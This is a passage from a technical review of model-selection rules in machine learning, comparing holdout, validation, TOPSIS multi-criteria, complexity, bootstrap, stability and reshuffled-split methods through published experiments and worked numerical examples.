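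Farias and colleagues tested two ways of dividing the data. Ordinary stratified splitting keeps the mix of classes the same in each part. Their own method, from *Similarity Based Stratified Splitting* (2020), also takes the similarity between examples into account. The average network scored 74.87% on the test set with ordinary splitting and 80.97% with their method, and they used only their method when comparing selection rules.

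The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen networks, in percent. Disagreement is the absolute difference between a network's scores on two sets, averaged over all six pairs of sets, in percentage points.

| Chosen by | Neurons | Training | Validation | Holdout | Test | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No choice (average of all networks) | 50.5 | 83.62 | 83.68 | 84.28 | 80.97 | – |
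| Training score | 73.5 | 92.45 | 87.47 | 91.28 | 85.06 | 4.66 |
| Validation score | 47.0 | 87.85 | 91.86 | 88.97 | 84.25 | 4.38 |
| Holdout score | 76.4 | 92.08 | 89.94 | 91.76 | 85.54 | 3.94 |
| All three scores (TOPSIS) | 76.0 | 91.49 | 91.10 | 91.50 | 85.42 | 3.84 |
| All three scores and network size (TOPSIS) | 10.3 | 87.59 | 88.36 | 87.83 | 82.90 | 3.54 |
| Test score (oracle selection) | 42.8 | 87.42 | 87.07 | 87.68 | 90.61 | 3.13 |

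### Three scores against the holdout score

Choosing by all three scores with the TOPSIS rule gave a test accuracy of 85.42%, against 85.54% for the holdout score alone. Farias and colleagues found no significant difference between the two using a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the paired differences by size. Compared with choosing by the validation score, the TOPSIS rule was 1.2 points more accurate, and the holdout score alone improved accuracy by slightly more.

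They recommend the three-score rule anyway, because it lowered disagreement significantly, from 3.94 to 3.84 points, and they take lower disagreement as a sign of robustness. The reduction is small and comes almost entirely from one pair of sets. A drop of 0.10 in the average over six pairs is a total drop of 0.60 points, and 0.51 of that came from the difference between training and validation scores, which fell from 2.77 to 2.26. Those two scores moved closer together because the rule chose networks that scored high on both sets. The difference between holdout and test scores, which matters more for predicting how a model will do on new data, fell only from 6.37 to 6.26.

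Much of that last difference is chance. The median dataset in the table has about 720 examples, so the test set and the holdout set have 72 each. For a network with 85% accuracy, scores on two sets of that size would differ by 4.7 points on average by chance alone.

Statistical significance is also hard to interpret here because all 18 runs on a dataset share one test set. If that set is unusual, it affects every run in the same way, so treating the runs as separate observations would make the evidence for differences in both accuracy and disagreement look stronger than it is.

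The three-score rule barely reduced the inflation of the winner's holdout score, which was the problem it was meant to fix. Its winner scored 6.1 points higher on holdout than on test, compared with 6.2 points for the network with the best holdout score. The average network, with no selection, scored 3.3 points higher on holdout than on test, so selection accounts for only about 2.8 points of the gap under the three-score rule and 2.9 under the holdout rule.

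The 3.3-point difference casts some doubt on the premise that a sound model should do equally well on every set. The fixed test set was harder on average, even though the networks had not been selected by any criterion and Farias and colleagues had split the data with a method meant to make the parts alike.

The networks in the experiment also showed little overfitting for the rule to detect. Their average training score, 83.62%, was slightly below their average validation score, so early stopping and the other precautions had largely prevented them from memorizing their training data. Even choosing by the training score alone gave a test accuracy of 85.06%, half a percentage point below the holdout rule. A high training score in this pool probably means a network was large enough and trained long enough to learn the pattern. That may be why including the training score did no harm, and the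 result might not carry over to networks trained until they fitted every example.

### Why the validation score did worse

The validation score used less information than the combined rules, and it was also the worst single score to choose by. Early stopping had already raised it by keeping versions of each network that happened to do well on their validation examples. The networks chosen by validation score had trained for 63 epochs on average, compared with 85 for those chosen by holdout score. This is consistent with some of the networks chosen by validation score having reached a high score early by chance.

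The eight copies of each network had different validation sets, so a copy with an easy set also had an advantage over the others. The holdout score allowed a fair comparison of all 5,600 networks.

The table shows how much of each winner's lead remained on the test set. The winner by validation score led the average network by 8.2 points on validation and 3.3 on test, so it kept about 40% of its lead. The winner by holdout score led by 7.5 points on holdout and 4.6 on test, so it kept about 61%. An equal-weight rule gives the training, validation and holdout scores the same influence, even though the validation score was less reliable than the holdout score.

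Averaging over the eight copies reduced the problem. In what Farias and colleagues describe as the most common approach, a researcher averages the validation scores of each design's copies, picks the best design, and then picks its best copy by validation score. This gave a test accuracy of 85.14%, only 0.3 points below the three-score rule, and they don't report a significance test for the difference. The common approach also didn't use the holdout set, so a researcher following it could have added those examples to the training or validation data.

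### Policies that used the test score

Farias and colleagues also applied TOPSIS to the holdout and test scores together, which gave a test accuracy of 89.65% and reduced disagreement to 2.67. Applying it to all four scores gave an accuracy of 88.88% and a disagreement of 2.48. They say that nobody should select by the test score in real use and include these policies as an upper reference. But they also draw conclusions from them, including that selecting by the holdout and test scores together would give more reliable estimates of real-world performance.

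Those figures can't support any conclusion about practice. A lender choosing a network doesn't know how that network will score on future loans, and a test score that helped pick the winner no longer measures it fairly. The small difference between holdout and test scores also follows from the selection, because the rule picks networks on which both happen to be high. Testing whether such a network does better on new data would have required a fifth set that no policy had used.

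Oracle selection reached 90.61%, about five points above the holdout rule's 85.54%. That gap overstates how much a better rule could gain, because the oracle's figure is inflated by taking the best of 5,600 scores on a small test set.

The other columns of the table show by how much. The oracle's winner beat the average network by 9.6 points on test but by only 3.4 points on both holdout and validation, which had not influenced the choice, so only about a third of its lead carried over to other data. It scored 87.07% on validation, compared with 89.94% for the winner by holdout score. The validation score played no part in either choice, though early stopping had raised both figures somewhat. On this evidence, the oracle's networks were probably worse on ordinary cases than those chosen by holdout score, and most of the apparent five-point gap is due to luck on one test set or a peculiarity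 of it.

### Adding network size and training time

Including the number of neurons as a criterion cut the average network from 76 neurons to 10. With 20 loan features and two classes, that would reduce the number of parameters from about 1,750 to about 230. Test accuracy fell 2.5 points, from 85.42% to 82.90%, a statistically significant loss under the Wilcoxon test.

The smaller networks scored lower on all four sets, which suggests that many of them were too small to learn the pattern, although Farias and colleagues argue that simpler models tend to generalize better. The equal weights help to explain why the scores dropped so much. Shrinking from 76 neurons to 10 covers two-thirds of the range from 100 neurons to one, so it counts roughly as much as moving two-thirds of the way from the worst score in the pool to the best on one of the accuracy criteria. Farias and colleagues note that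 different weights would give different results, but they didn't test any. A lender running the model on an ordinary computer has no use for the smaller size, though it could matter on a very small device.

They also added the number of training epochs as a criterion, reasoning that networks that stop very early may have had a poor starting point. Preferring longer training barely changed test accuracy, which was 82.96%. Preferring shorter training lowered it to 80.48%, slightly below the average for the pool. They suggest removing networks that stopped too early instead of rewarding long training.

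### The comparisons that are missing

The three-score rule uses more scores than the holdout rule and combines them by TOPSIS. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes, because it doesn't include a simpler way of combining the same scores. The most useful missing baseline is the plain average of the validation and holdout scores, which would use the extra held-back data and leave out the training score. If that average had matched or beaten 85.42%, neither TOPSIS nor the training score would have been needed. An average that gave the noisier validation scores less weight would also be worth testing.

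Running TOPSIS on only the validation and holdout scores would have shown what the training score adds. Combining the average of the eight copies' validation scores with their holdout scores would have shown how much a less noisy validation score improves the result. Farias and colleagues cite Ng's proposal to pass over the top-scoring model but didn't run it because they considered it too demanding. They also didn't test any rule that penalizes a gap between scores.

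## Other second criteria: the gap, complexity and stability

Other researchers have tested rules that penalize a gap between scores. They have also combined the validation or training score with a model's complexity or with how much the model changes when the data change. Each criterion matters for what it adds to the validation score.

### Subtracting the train–validation gap

Shu (2026), in *Validation-Frontier Representation Selection under Constrained Observation*, studies which input features a system should use when some are costly to collect or often missing. Each candidate combines a set of features with a simple classifier, and Shu picks the candidate with the highest value of

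score = validation − λ × cost − μ × max(training − validation, 0)

The cost rises with the number of features. The researcher fixes the weights λ and μ in advance. The last term is the train–validation gap, which counts as zero if the validation score is higher than the training score.

Consider two invented models, A (0.99 on training, 0.94 on validation) and B (0.86 and 0.85). If we ignore cost, the formula gives A a score of 0.94 − 0.05μ and B a score of 0.85 − 0.01μ, so B scores higher only if μ > 0.09/0.04 = 2.25.

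| μ | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.940 | 0.850 | A |
| 1 | 0.890 | 0.840 | A |
| 2.25 | 0.8275 | 0.8275 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.790 | 0.820 | B |

A researcher who wants B must therefore let one point of gap cancel more than two points of validation accuracy. A penalty that strong can easily reject a better model. Suppose one network scores 80% on training and 75% on validation, and another scores 90% and 80%. Any μ above 1 picks the first, although the second is five points better on loans it didn't train on. The penalty counts everything a network gains on the training data against it, including what it gains by learning the real pattern.

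If every candidate fits its training data perfectly, the penalty doesn't change their ranking, because the score becomes (1 + μ) × validation − μ, which increases with the validation score.

Shu tested the selector on three small standard datasets under five conditions, such as missing values or few training rows, with three random seeds each. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. The selected candidates averaged 92.6% on test data, which was not significantly different from the 93.6% for a classifier given every feature plus markers for missing values. The selector used far fewer features (8.6 on average instead of 31.3) and had a smaller train–validation gap (2.4 points instead of 6.0).

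The original features without the markers did better still, at 94.5%, and also beat the selector on Shu's own combined score. In a broader test, the selector was 2.1 points less accurate than the original features. Shu claims only a better trade-off between accuracy and cost. Shu didn't compare the selector with choosing from the same candidates by validation score alone, so the experiment can't show whether the gap term made the choice better or worse.

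### Rewarding equal errors on two halves

An older experiment did include plain validation selection. Žegklitz and Pošík (2015), in *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, studied programs that evolve a formula by repeatedly combining and altering the best members of a population. Three of the methods they compared differ in how they use the training data:

- The standard method uses all of it, both to guide the evolution and to pick the final formula.
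- Backwarding uses one half to guide the evolution and picks the formula with the lowest error on the other half, which is ordinary validation selection.
- Validation Start uses w₁ × (error on the first half) + w₂ × (absolute difference between the errors on the two halves) for both purposes. The weights are random, add up to 1 and stay fixed during a run.

They ran each method 96 times on six datasets. Four of these were classification tasks, with the following median test errors:

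| Dataset | Standard | Backwarding | Validation Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals | 32.6% | 32.7% | 33.1% |
| Cluster in cluster | 5.5% | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| Half-kernel | 18.8% | 24.6% | 25.4% |
| Breast cancer | 7.6% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Validation Start was significantly worse than the standard method on all four, and significantly worse than Backwarding on the spirals and the breast cancer data. On the other two datasets, which required predicting a number, the three methods didn't differ significantly.

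One likely reason is that a bad formula can also have similar error rates on both halves. Whenever w₁ is below 0.2, Validation Start ranks a formula that is wrong on 30% of both halves above one that is wrong on 10% of the first and 15% of the second. The breast cancer results fit this explanation. The training errors of the formulas that Validation Start chose varied about four times as much as those from Backwarding, so some runs probably ended with very poor formulas.

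Backwarding also did worse than the standard method on two datasets. The evolved formulas were short and overfitted little, so holding back half of the data probably hurt more than it helped. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the final choice, because the difference term influenced the whole evolution.

### Training error plus a charge for complexity

Choosing a model with a complexity penalty doesn't require held-out data. The researcher trains one model at each level of complexity on all the data, adds a penalty for complexity to each training error, and picks the model with the lowest total. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, compared two such rules with hold-out selection, in which they trained on 90% of the examples and chose the model by its error on the remaining 10%.

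Let e be the training error, d the complexity and m the number of examples. The two penalty rules minimize

- guaranteed risk minimization (GRM), in a simplified form: e + (d/m) × (1 + √(1 + e × m/d))
- minimum description length (MDL): H(e) + H(d/m), where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

GRM takes the training error and adds an allowance for how far it could be below the true error. MDL adds up the bits needed to write down the model and the bits needed to list its mistakes.

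The task was artificial, so Kearns and colleagues could calculate every model's true error. Each example was a point on a line from 0 to 1. The true label switched back and forth across 100 equal segments, and 20% of the recorded labels were wrong. A model of complexity d could switch its prediction at most d times, so the right complexity was about 100. A model that matched every recorded label, including the wrong ones, needed about 0.32m + 36 switches. Putting both models into the formulas gives:

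| Examples | Switches | Training error | GRM total | MDL total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 20% | 0.36 | 1.01 |
| 2,000 | 676 | 0% | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 4,000 | 1,316 | 0% | 0.66 | 0.91 |

With 2,000 examples, MDL selects the model that has memorized about 400 wrong labels, but with 4,000 it selects the right one. GRM instead selects too simple a model on small samples. With 500 examples, its total was lowest at about 40 switches, too few to follow the true pattern.

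In the experiments, MDL had the lowest true error up to about 1,000 examples, and GRM had the lowest from there to about 2,500. After that, all three methods did about equally well. Hold-out selection was never the best, but it stayed fairly close to the better penalty rule and did much better than the worse one. With 40% of the labels wrong, MDL was still memorizing at 15,000 examples.

Changing the size of the penalty didn't solve the problem. When Kearns and colleagues halved GRM's complexity penalty, it did better on small samples but then memorized the data over a long range of larger sample sizes. Raising MDL's penalty made it add too few switches.

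They also proved that no penalty rule works well on every problem. In one problem, the true label never changes but some recorded labels are wrong. The best model has no switches, although the training error falls steadily as switches are added. In the other, the label depends on whether an odd number of features are on, among a set of features half as large as the sample. The training error barely falls until the model can use all of these features, and only that complex model predicts well.

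A penalty rule uses only the training error and the complexity. If it accepts the complex model in the second problem, it must also accept a complex one in the first, where the training error favors complexity even more. The model it chooses therefore has a true error well above the best available on at least one of the two problems, while hold-out selection does well on both. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that they had to tune the two problems to the sample size and that the second is unusual.

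Hold-out selection has a more general guarantee. With high probability, its error is at most what any other method would achieve on the 90% of examples used for training, plus a term that shrinks as the held-out set grows. It can do much worse than another method only when training on the last 10% of the data would have sharply reduced that method's error.

A complexity penalty therefore assumes a particular relationship between training error and true error. Like Schaffer's pruning, it helps when that assumption suits the problem.

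### Letting the amount of overfitting set the weight

The .632+ bootstrap, which Efron and Tibshirani (1997) introduced in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, also uses the training error but gives it less weight as overfitting grows. A bootstrap sample consists of n examples drawn with replacement from a dataset of n, so some examples repeat and others are left out. The chance that a particular example is left out is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 0.368, so each sample contains about 63.2% of the distinct examples.

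The researcher trains a model on each of, say, 50 bootstrap samples and scores every example only with the models that didn't train on it. The average error, E, is usually too high because each model trains on fewer distinct examples than the full dataset contains. The training error, e, of the model fitted to all the data is usually too low. An earlier rule by Efron mixed the two in fixed proportions, 0.368e + 0.632E.

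The fixed mixture underestimates the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier on random labels. If half the labels are positive and none depend on the features, the true error is 50%, and so is E on average. But this classifier makes no training errors, so e is zero and the mixture gives 0.632 × 50% = 31.6%.

The .632+ rule first estimates the no-information rate γ, the error the classifier would have if labels and features were unrelated. If b is the share of positive labels and g the share of positive predictions, then γ = b(1 − g) + (1 − b)g. The remaining steps are

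R = (E − e) / (γ − e)

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368R)

estimate = (1 − w) × e + w × E

R measures overfitting on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as if there were nothing to learn). For the nearest-neighbour classifier, γ is 50%, so R = 1 and w = 0.632/0.632 = 1. The training error so gets no weight, and the estimate is 50%, which is correct.

This can change which model a researcher picks. Suppose most features are useless, and half of the labels and half of each model's predictions are positive. A nearest-neighbour classifier has e = 0% and E = 48%, and a linear classifier has e = 35% and E = 36%.

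| Classifier | Fixed mixture | R | Weight on training error | .632+ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 30.3% | 0.96 | 0.02 | 46.9% |
| Linear | 35.6% | 0.07 | 0.35 | 35.6% |

The fixed mixture picks the nearly useless classifier, and .632+ picks the linear one. But E alone would also have picked the linear one, so the training error isn't needed to identify it.

The .632+ estimator can give a less noisy estimate than leave-one-out cross-validation. Across 24 experiments, its typical (root-mean-square) error was a median of 78% of cross-validation's. Efron and Tibshirani attribute part of the improvement to a cap that stops E from exceeding the no-information rate. The cap also makes useless models look better than they are. In two experiments with nearest-neighbour classifiers and random labels, using 14 and 20 examples, .632+ estimated the error at 41.3% and 43.9% on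 average, when the true error was 50%.

These experiments measured how close each estimate came to the true error, not whether it led to a better choice among candidates. A less noisy score should help if its remaining bias is similar for every candidate, but here the bias depends on how much a candidate overfits.

### Stability

Refitting a model on altered data also shows how much the model depends on particular examples. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* uses this as its second criterion. For each setting under comparison, the researcher

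1. trains one model on all the data and one model without each fold
2. takes one fold and calculates, for every example, the absolute change in the model's loss (its error on that example) when that fold is left out of training
3. averages the changes over all examples, repeats this for each fold, and keeps the largest average as the setting's instability

The rule picks the setting that minimizes cross-validation error + α × instability. For examples in the missing fold, the change is the difference between a model that trained on them and one that didn't, much like a train–validation gap measured example by example. For the other examples, it measures how far the rest of the fit moved.

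Suppose one setting has a cross-validation error of 10.0 and an instability of 4.0, and another has 10.5 and 2.0. The second is chosen if α is above 0.25. The paper supports this kind of trade by proving that, with high probability, a setting's true error is at most the sum of its cross-validation error, a term that grows with its instability, and terms that are the same for every setting. Among settings with equal cross-validation error, the most stable one therefore has the lowest bound on its true error.

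The paper tunes α by nested cross-validation. The researcher tries each value on a short list, keeps the α with the lowest total error on the outer folds and applies it to all the data. The list includes zero, which gives ordinary cross-validation, and ties go to the smallest α. Tuning can therefore drop the second criterion if it doesn't reduce the error, which wasn't possible with the equal weights of Farias and colleagues.

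The experiments covered 13 real datasets in which the task was to predict a number, with ten training and test splits each. They used sparse regression, which limits the number of features in a linear formula, and decision trees. The table shows the average change in squared test error relative to ordinary five-fold cross-validation.

| Rule | Sparse regression | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Stability penalty with tuned α | 5.6% lower | 6.8% lower |
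| Five-fold cross-validation averaged over 20 random partitions | 3.1% lower | 2.7% higher |
| Least variable predictions among equally or more restricted settings | 24.7% higher | 27.2% higher |

The last rule, adapted from an earlier method called ESCV, uses cross-validation only to limit complexity, then picks the most stable setting within that limit. Its poor results show that stability is useful only alongside a direct measure of error.

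The stability penalty helped on average, but its effect varied widely between datasets. With sparse regression, it lowered the test error on four datasets, raised it on five and left it about the same on four. Three small datasets, with 25, 44 and 120 examples, account for nearly all of the average gain. With decision trees, the penalty did better on nine datasets and worse on four. On the dataset with 25 examples, it lowered the error by 14% with sparse regression and raised it by 34% with trees, but both figures are very noisy because each test split has only two or three examples.

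The stability penalty gained the most on datasets with more features than examples: 10.7% for sparse regression and 12.3% for trees. For sparse regression, averaging over many partitions reduced the error on those datasets by 10.6%, almost as much, so a large part of the gain may come from a less noisy choice and not from stability itself. Averaging didn't help trees, so their gain is better evidence for the stability penalty. On datasets with more examples than features, like the loans, the penalty gained 3.2% and 4.2%.

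It also took about 18 times as long as ordinary cross-validation for sparse regression and about 42 times as long for trees. The outer loop did make the reported error more accurate. For trees, the ordinary cross-validation error was 10.3% below the test error of the chosen model, while the outer-loop error was 0.2% above it.

A theoretical analysis covers ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients of a linear formula. With two shrinkage settings to choose from and enough data, the penalty lowers the expected error when the signal is weak relative to the noise and raises it when the signal is strong. In simulations with 20 examples and 20 features, the penalty lowered the error by up to about 6% on noisy data and raised it by at most about 2% on cleaner data. Tuning α reduces these losses but doesn't eliminate them, because the outer loop used for tuning is noisy too.

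### Models that fit the training data perfectly

When all the models fit their training data perfectly, neither a gap penalty nor a complexity penalty based on training error helps to choose among them. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proposes choosing among such models by how much their predictions on new inputs depend on the training sample.

On an artificial task with 4,096 examples and noisy labels, four standard methods all had a training error of 0.1%, but their true errors were very different. The second column below shows, in bits, how much a method's predictions vary between training samples. It is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction.

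| Method | Variation in predictions | Error above the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.045 bits | 0.5 points |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 bits | 6.4 points |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 bits | 12.5 points |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 bits | 13.1 points |

Instability adds directly to error if a method's most common prediction for each input is the right one, because any other prediction is then a mistake caused by the particular training sample. Suppose 20% of labels are randomly wrong and a method departs from its usual prediction on 10% of inputs. On those inputs, it matches the recorded label 20% of the time instead of 80%, so its error rises by 0.6 × 10% = 6 percentage points.

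To estimate the variation from a single dataset, the researcher splits the training data in half, trains one copy of each candidate on each half, and compares the copies' predictions on unlabelled inputs. With two copies, Nikolaou's formula reduces to about 1.36 times the share of inputs on which their predictions differ, so the rule picks the candidate whose two copies' predictions match most often. A lender could use applications whose outcomes aren't known yet as the unlabelled inputs, provided they resemble the loans the model will assess.

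The halves of the training data must not overlap. In five-fold cross-validation, a mislabelled loan is in the training data of four of the five models, so those four tend to repeat the same mistake and look consistent.

Nikolaou tested the rule in 225 cases, combining 15 real datasets, three kinds of added label errors and five random seeds. One pool held six methods designed to fit their training data perfectly, and another held 19 settings, including simpler and more restricted models. The table shows how many percentage points higher the chosen model's test error was than the best candidate's. "Cost" is the computing time for the six methods, relative to one hold-out fit.

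| Rule | Cost | Six methods | All 19 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out selection on 20% of the data | 1.0 | 1.36 | 3.26 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 1.2 | 0.98 | 2.13 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5.0 | 0.56 | 1.96 |
| Two halves compared | 1.3 | 0.55 | 7.48 |
| Two halves compared, three random splits | 3.4 | 0.31 | 6.50 |
| Two halves compared, plus a vote of the pool | 2.4 | 0.33 | 2.20 |

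Among the six methods, comparing two halves beat hold-out selection by 0.8 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 1.2. It matched five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the compute. With three random splits, it beat five-fold by about 0.3 points.

The rule did much worse than hold-out selection on the larger pool. A restricted model can give almost the same predictions whatever data it learns from and still be wrong. In the extreme case, a model that approves every loan always gives the same answer, so the rule would always rate it best. Nikolaou also tried keeping only the candidates that fit their training data before applying the rule. This removed the best candidate in 85% of cases, because with noisy labels the best model usually didn't fit all of them.

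The last rule in the table adds a check on whether a candidate's usual prediction is right. Let D be the share of inputs on which that prediction differs from a vote of all the candidates, and let π be the share on which the candidate departs from its own usual prediction. With two classes, the rule picks the candidate with the lowest D + π(1 − 2D). This score would equal the candidate's error rate if the vote were always right and the two kinds of departure were independent. Adding the vote brought the larger pool's result close to that of two-fold cross-validation, but five-fold cross-validation was still better.

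Label errors that go mostly in one direction cause another problem. If the clerks record 40% of bad loans as good and never make the opposite mistake, a loan with a true default probability of 70% has only a 42% chance of being labeled bad. A model that learns these labels well flags a loan only if its true default probability is above 83%. All the candidates learn the same wrong threshold, so their predictions can be perfectly consistent even when they are wrong. When label errors depended on the class, comparing two halves was 1.21 points worse than the best choice, against 1.00 for five-fold cross-validation. Adding the vote reduced this to 0.57 points.

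### Where a second criterion has beaten plain validation

Two of these criteria have lowered average test error on real datasets. The stability penalty improved on five-fold cross-validation, mainly on small datasets and those with more features than examples. Comparing two halves improved on hold-out selection, but only among models that fit their training data perfectly and with label errors added. Each complexity penalty beat hold-out selection on an artificial task, but only at some sample sizes. Neither experiment with a gap between scores showed a gain in accuracy, and the tests of .632+ didn't cover choosing a model.

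Both successful criteria require training each candidate again on different data, so they can't be calculated from the training, validation and holdout scores of one finished network. Farias and colleagues could have measured how much predictions varied among the eight copies of each design. But any two copies shared six-sevenths of their training data, and Nikolaou's results suggest that such copies would look more consistent than they should.

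## Simpler rules and what each one costs

A researcher can keep a single score and measure it more precisely, stop the search sooner, or hold back some data for the final choice. Some of these remedies use up examples and others computing time. A few improve the choice of model but make the winner's score less accurate, so researchers need to assess the two effects separately.

### A less noisy score

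The amount by which the winner's score overstates its true performance is proportional to the noise in the scores, so the most direct remedy is to measure every candidate more precisely. A larger validation set does this, but a lender with 1,000 loans has to take the additional examples from the training set. Cross-validation and repeated random splits use the same loans several times, which requires extra training.

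Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, worked out how much precision the extra training buys. Let α be the share of examples in each validation set and M the number of random splits. In large samples, the variance of a candidate's average score, relative to cross-validation on the same data, is

1 + (1 − α) / (Mα)

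With α = 20%, one split has 5 times the variance of cross-validation, five splits have 1.8 times and 25 splits have 1.16 times. Five random splits take as many training runs as five-fold cross-validation but are less precise, because about a third of the examples never land in any of the five validation sets. Repeating cross-validation with new folds doesn't lower the variance in this large-sample calculation, since every example already counts equally. It can still help in small samples, where the result depends more on the particular partition.

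Schneider and colleagues estimated the practical effect from their 14,400 random searches. In their reference case, test regret was 1.1 points and the winner's validation score was 3.0 points too high. The table shows how much each change reduced those two figures.

| Change from one split of 500 examples | Training runs per candidate | Reduction in test regret | Reduction in the winner's overestimate |
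|---|---|---|---|
| Five random splits | 5 | 0.54 points | 1.7 points |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 0.58 points | 2.0 points |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 25 | 0.74 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 examples, one split | 1 | 0.54 points | 1.3 points |
| 5,000 examples, one split | 1 | 1.03 points | 2.6 points |

These figures are averages, because the underlying model assumes that a change has the same effect for every algorithm and performance measure. Five-fold cross-validation improved the choice about as much as doubling the data. Repeating it five times took five times the computing and added only another 0.16 points, although it removed most of the remaining overestimate. Schneider and colleagues suggest saving some of that computing by dropping a candidate as soon as it scores poorly on its first few folds.

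Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, compared one validation split with five-fold cross-validation on a benchmark of 36 datasets, trying 100 settings per model. Cross-validation was almost always better on the test data. The average log loss (a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the outcomes) fell from 0.40 to 0.34 for a simple neural network and from 0.36 to 0.34 for boosted trees. Part of that gain came from averaging the predictions of the five fold models, which usually helps by itself, rather than from choosing better settings. To get that part of the gain, the lender would have to keep and run five models instead of one. The comparison left out four large datasets because five-fold cross-validation would have taken too much computing.

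The choice of split also changed which kind of model looked best. On one dataset, the single split made the neural network look worse than boosted trees when both could perform about equally well. On another, it made the boosted trees look worse than they should have.

A researcher using Bayesian optimization can get more out of a single split by choosing the setting with the best predicted score instead of the best observed one. Bayesian optimization already fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, of how the score depends on the settings, so this requires no further training. The surrogate also smooths out some of the noise in the scores. According to Schneider and colleagues, Lévesque (2018) tried this when tuning support vector machines, a type of classifier, on 118 datasets and found that it improved performance on new data.

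The other method keeps the results on individual validation examples instead of averaging them. *Lexidate* (Hernandez, Saini and Moore, 2024) uses it in a program that evolves pipelines of data preparation and learning algorithm. To choose a parent for the next generation, the program goes through the validation examples one at a time in random order. At each example it discards every pipeline that got it wrong, unless all the remaining ones did. This favours pipelines that get unusual combinations of examples right, even if their average isn't the highest. The program still makes the final choice by average accuracy, and breaks ties by taking the pipeline with the fewest parameters.

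A single held-out split needs a tenth of the training runs of ten-fold cross-validation. Hernandez and colleagues compared the two on six tasks, with 40 runs each. They found no significant difference in accuracy on four tasks with 30% of the data held out, on three with 50% and on two with 10%. On two tasks, all three splits differed significantly from cross-validation. Forty runs can be too few to detect small differences.

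### A smoother measure than accuracy

Accuracy depends only on whether a predicted probability falls on the right side of a cut-off. If a loan goes bad and the cut-off is 50%, a network that gave it a 49% chance of default and one that gave it 5% count as equally wrong. Log loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The first network gets a log loss of 0.71 and the second 3.00. Log loss can therefore distinguish between networks with the same accuracy, without more data or training.

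The evidence for log loss is mixed. In Schneider and colleagues' searches, the odds of any overtuning were about 25% higher with log loss than with accuracy, but when overtuning occurred, its relative size was less than half as large. Log loss can also depend heavily on a few examples. Giving a probability of 0.1% to something that then happens produces a loss of 6.9, as much as ten predictions of 50% combined. A lender who cares about the number of wrong decisions may therefore reject a good model because of a few overconfident predictions.

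Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, tested a related choice, which version of a network to keep from a single training run. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and larger ones on two image collections. When training ran to its full length, choosing the version by accuracy, or whichever measure mattered in the end, often did as well as or better than choosing by a validation loss. When the same measure also decided when to stop training, accuracy-type measures could do worse, because stopping ruled out any later versions. No measure was best throughout. A lender can reasonably use log loss to decide when to stop training each network and accuracy to compare the finished ones, but should test that combination, since these experiments didn't compare many different networks.

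### A fresh random split for every candidate

Researchers normally score all candidates on the same validation examples, because luck that raises every score equally can't change the ranking. Nagler and colleagues instead tested a procedure that draws a new random split into training and validation data for each setting, keeps the setting with the best score, and retrains it on all the data.

Using a fresh validation split for each setting could help. Suppose a search tries 20 good settings with a true accuracy of 85% and five bad ones with 82%, and the standard error on 100 loans is 3.7 points. Suppose also that on any one validation set the good settings all make the same mistakes, as do the bad ones, and the two groups' errors are independent. With a fixed split, all the settings in a group get the same score, and the bad group's score is higher 28% of the time. With a fresh split for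 each setting and independent errors, the 20 good settings have more chances than the five bad ones to get a high score by luck, and a bad setting wins about 4% of the time.

The result reverses if the fixed split raises or lowers both groups equally. The fixed split would then always lead to a good setting, and reshuffling would add the 4% risk of a bad one. Real reshuffled splits overlap because they come from the same dataset, so neither effect would be as large as in the example.

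Nagler and colleagues prove a bound on the expected regret compared with the best setting tried:

expected regret ≤ σ√d × [8 + B(τ) − A(τ)]

Here σ is the noise in the scores, d is the number of hyperparameters, and τ measures how much of the original correlation between candidates' errors remains, from 1 with a fixed split down to 0. B reflects the risk that a poor setting is chosen by luck, and A reflects the chance that a setting near the best gets a lucky score. Both tend to grow as τ falls, so reshuffling helps only when A grows faster. If the true differences between settings are large compared with the noise, A is zero and reshuffling can only make the bound worse. The constants are too loose for the bound to predict actual losses.

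They checked this reasoning with 10,000 simulated searches for each combination of conditions, using a single hyperparameter and a valley-shaped true error. Reshuffling helped when the valley was shallow, so that many settings were nearly as good as the best, and when neighbouring settings shared little of their noise. It hurt when the noise was strongly shared.

In the main experiment, on ten real two-class datasets, reshuffling improved results most with a single validation split. Scored by ROC AUC, a reshuffled single split did about as well as ordinary five-fold cross-validation, with a fifth of the training runs during the search. Reshuffling made little difference to cross-validation, which uses every example however the folds are drawn. It improved the results of random search and two Bayesian optimization programs, and the differences between them shrank.

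With log loss and small samples, reshuffling usually made the final model worse. Nagler and colleagues connect this to an assumption in their theory that fails for measures as sensitive as log loss. They tested only two-class problems on tabular data, so the benefit may not extend to images or text.

In Schneider and colleagues' later analysis of the same searches, reshuffling with a single split and ROC AUC cut the odds of overtuning by 23%, its relative size by 24% and test regret by 0.6 points. But it also made the winner's validation score too high by another 5.5 points, because reshuffled scores share less of their error and luck raises the top score further above the rest. Averaged over all measures and ways of splitting, reshuffling slightly increased overtuning.

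A lender who reshuffles therefore needs a separate test set to find out how good the chosen network is. With reshuffling, one program draws every split at random and computes every score, whereas the agents before AIRA2 let each candidate choose its own split.

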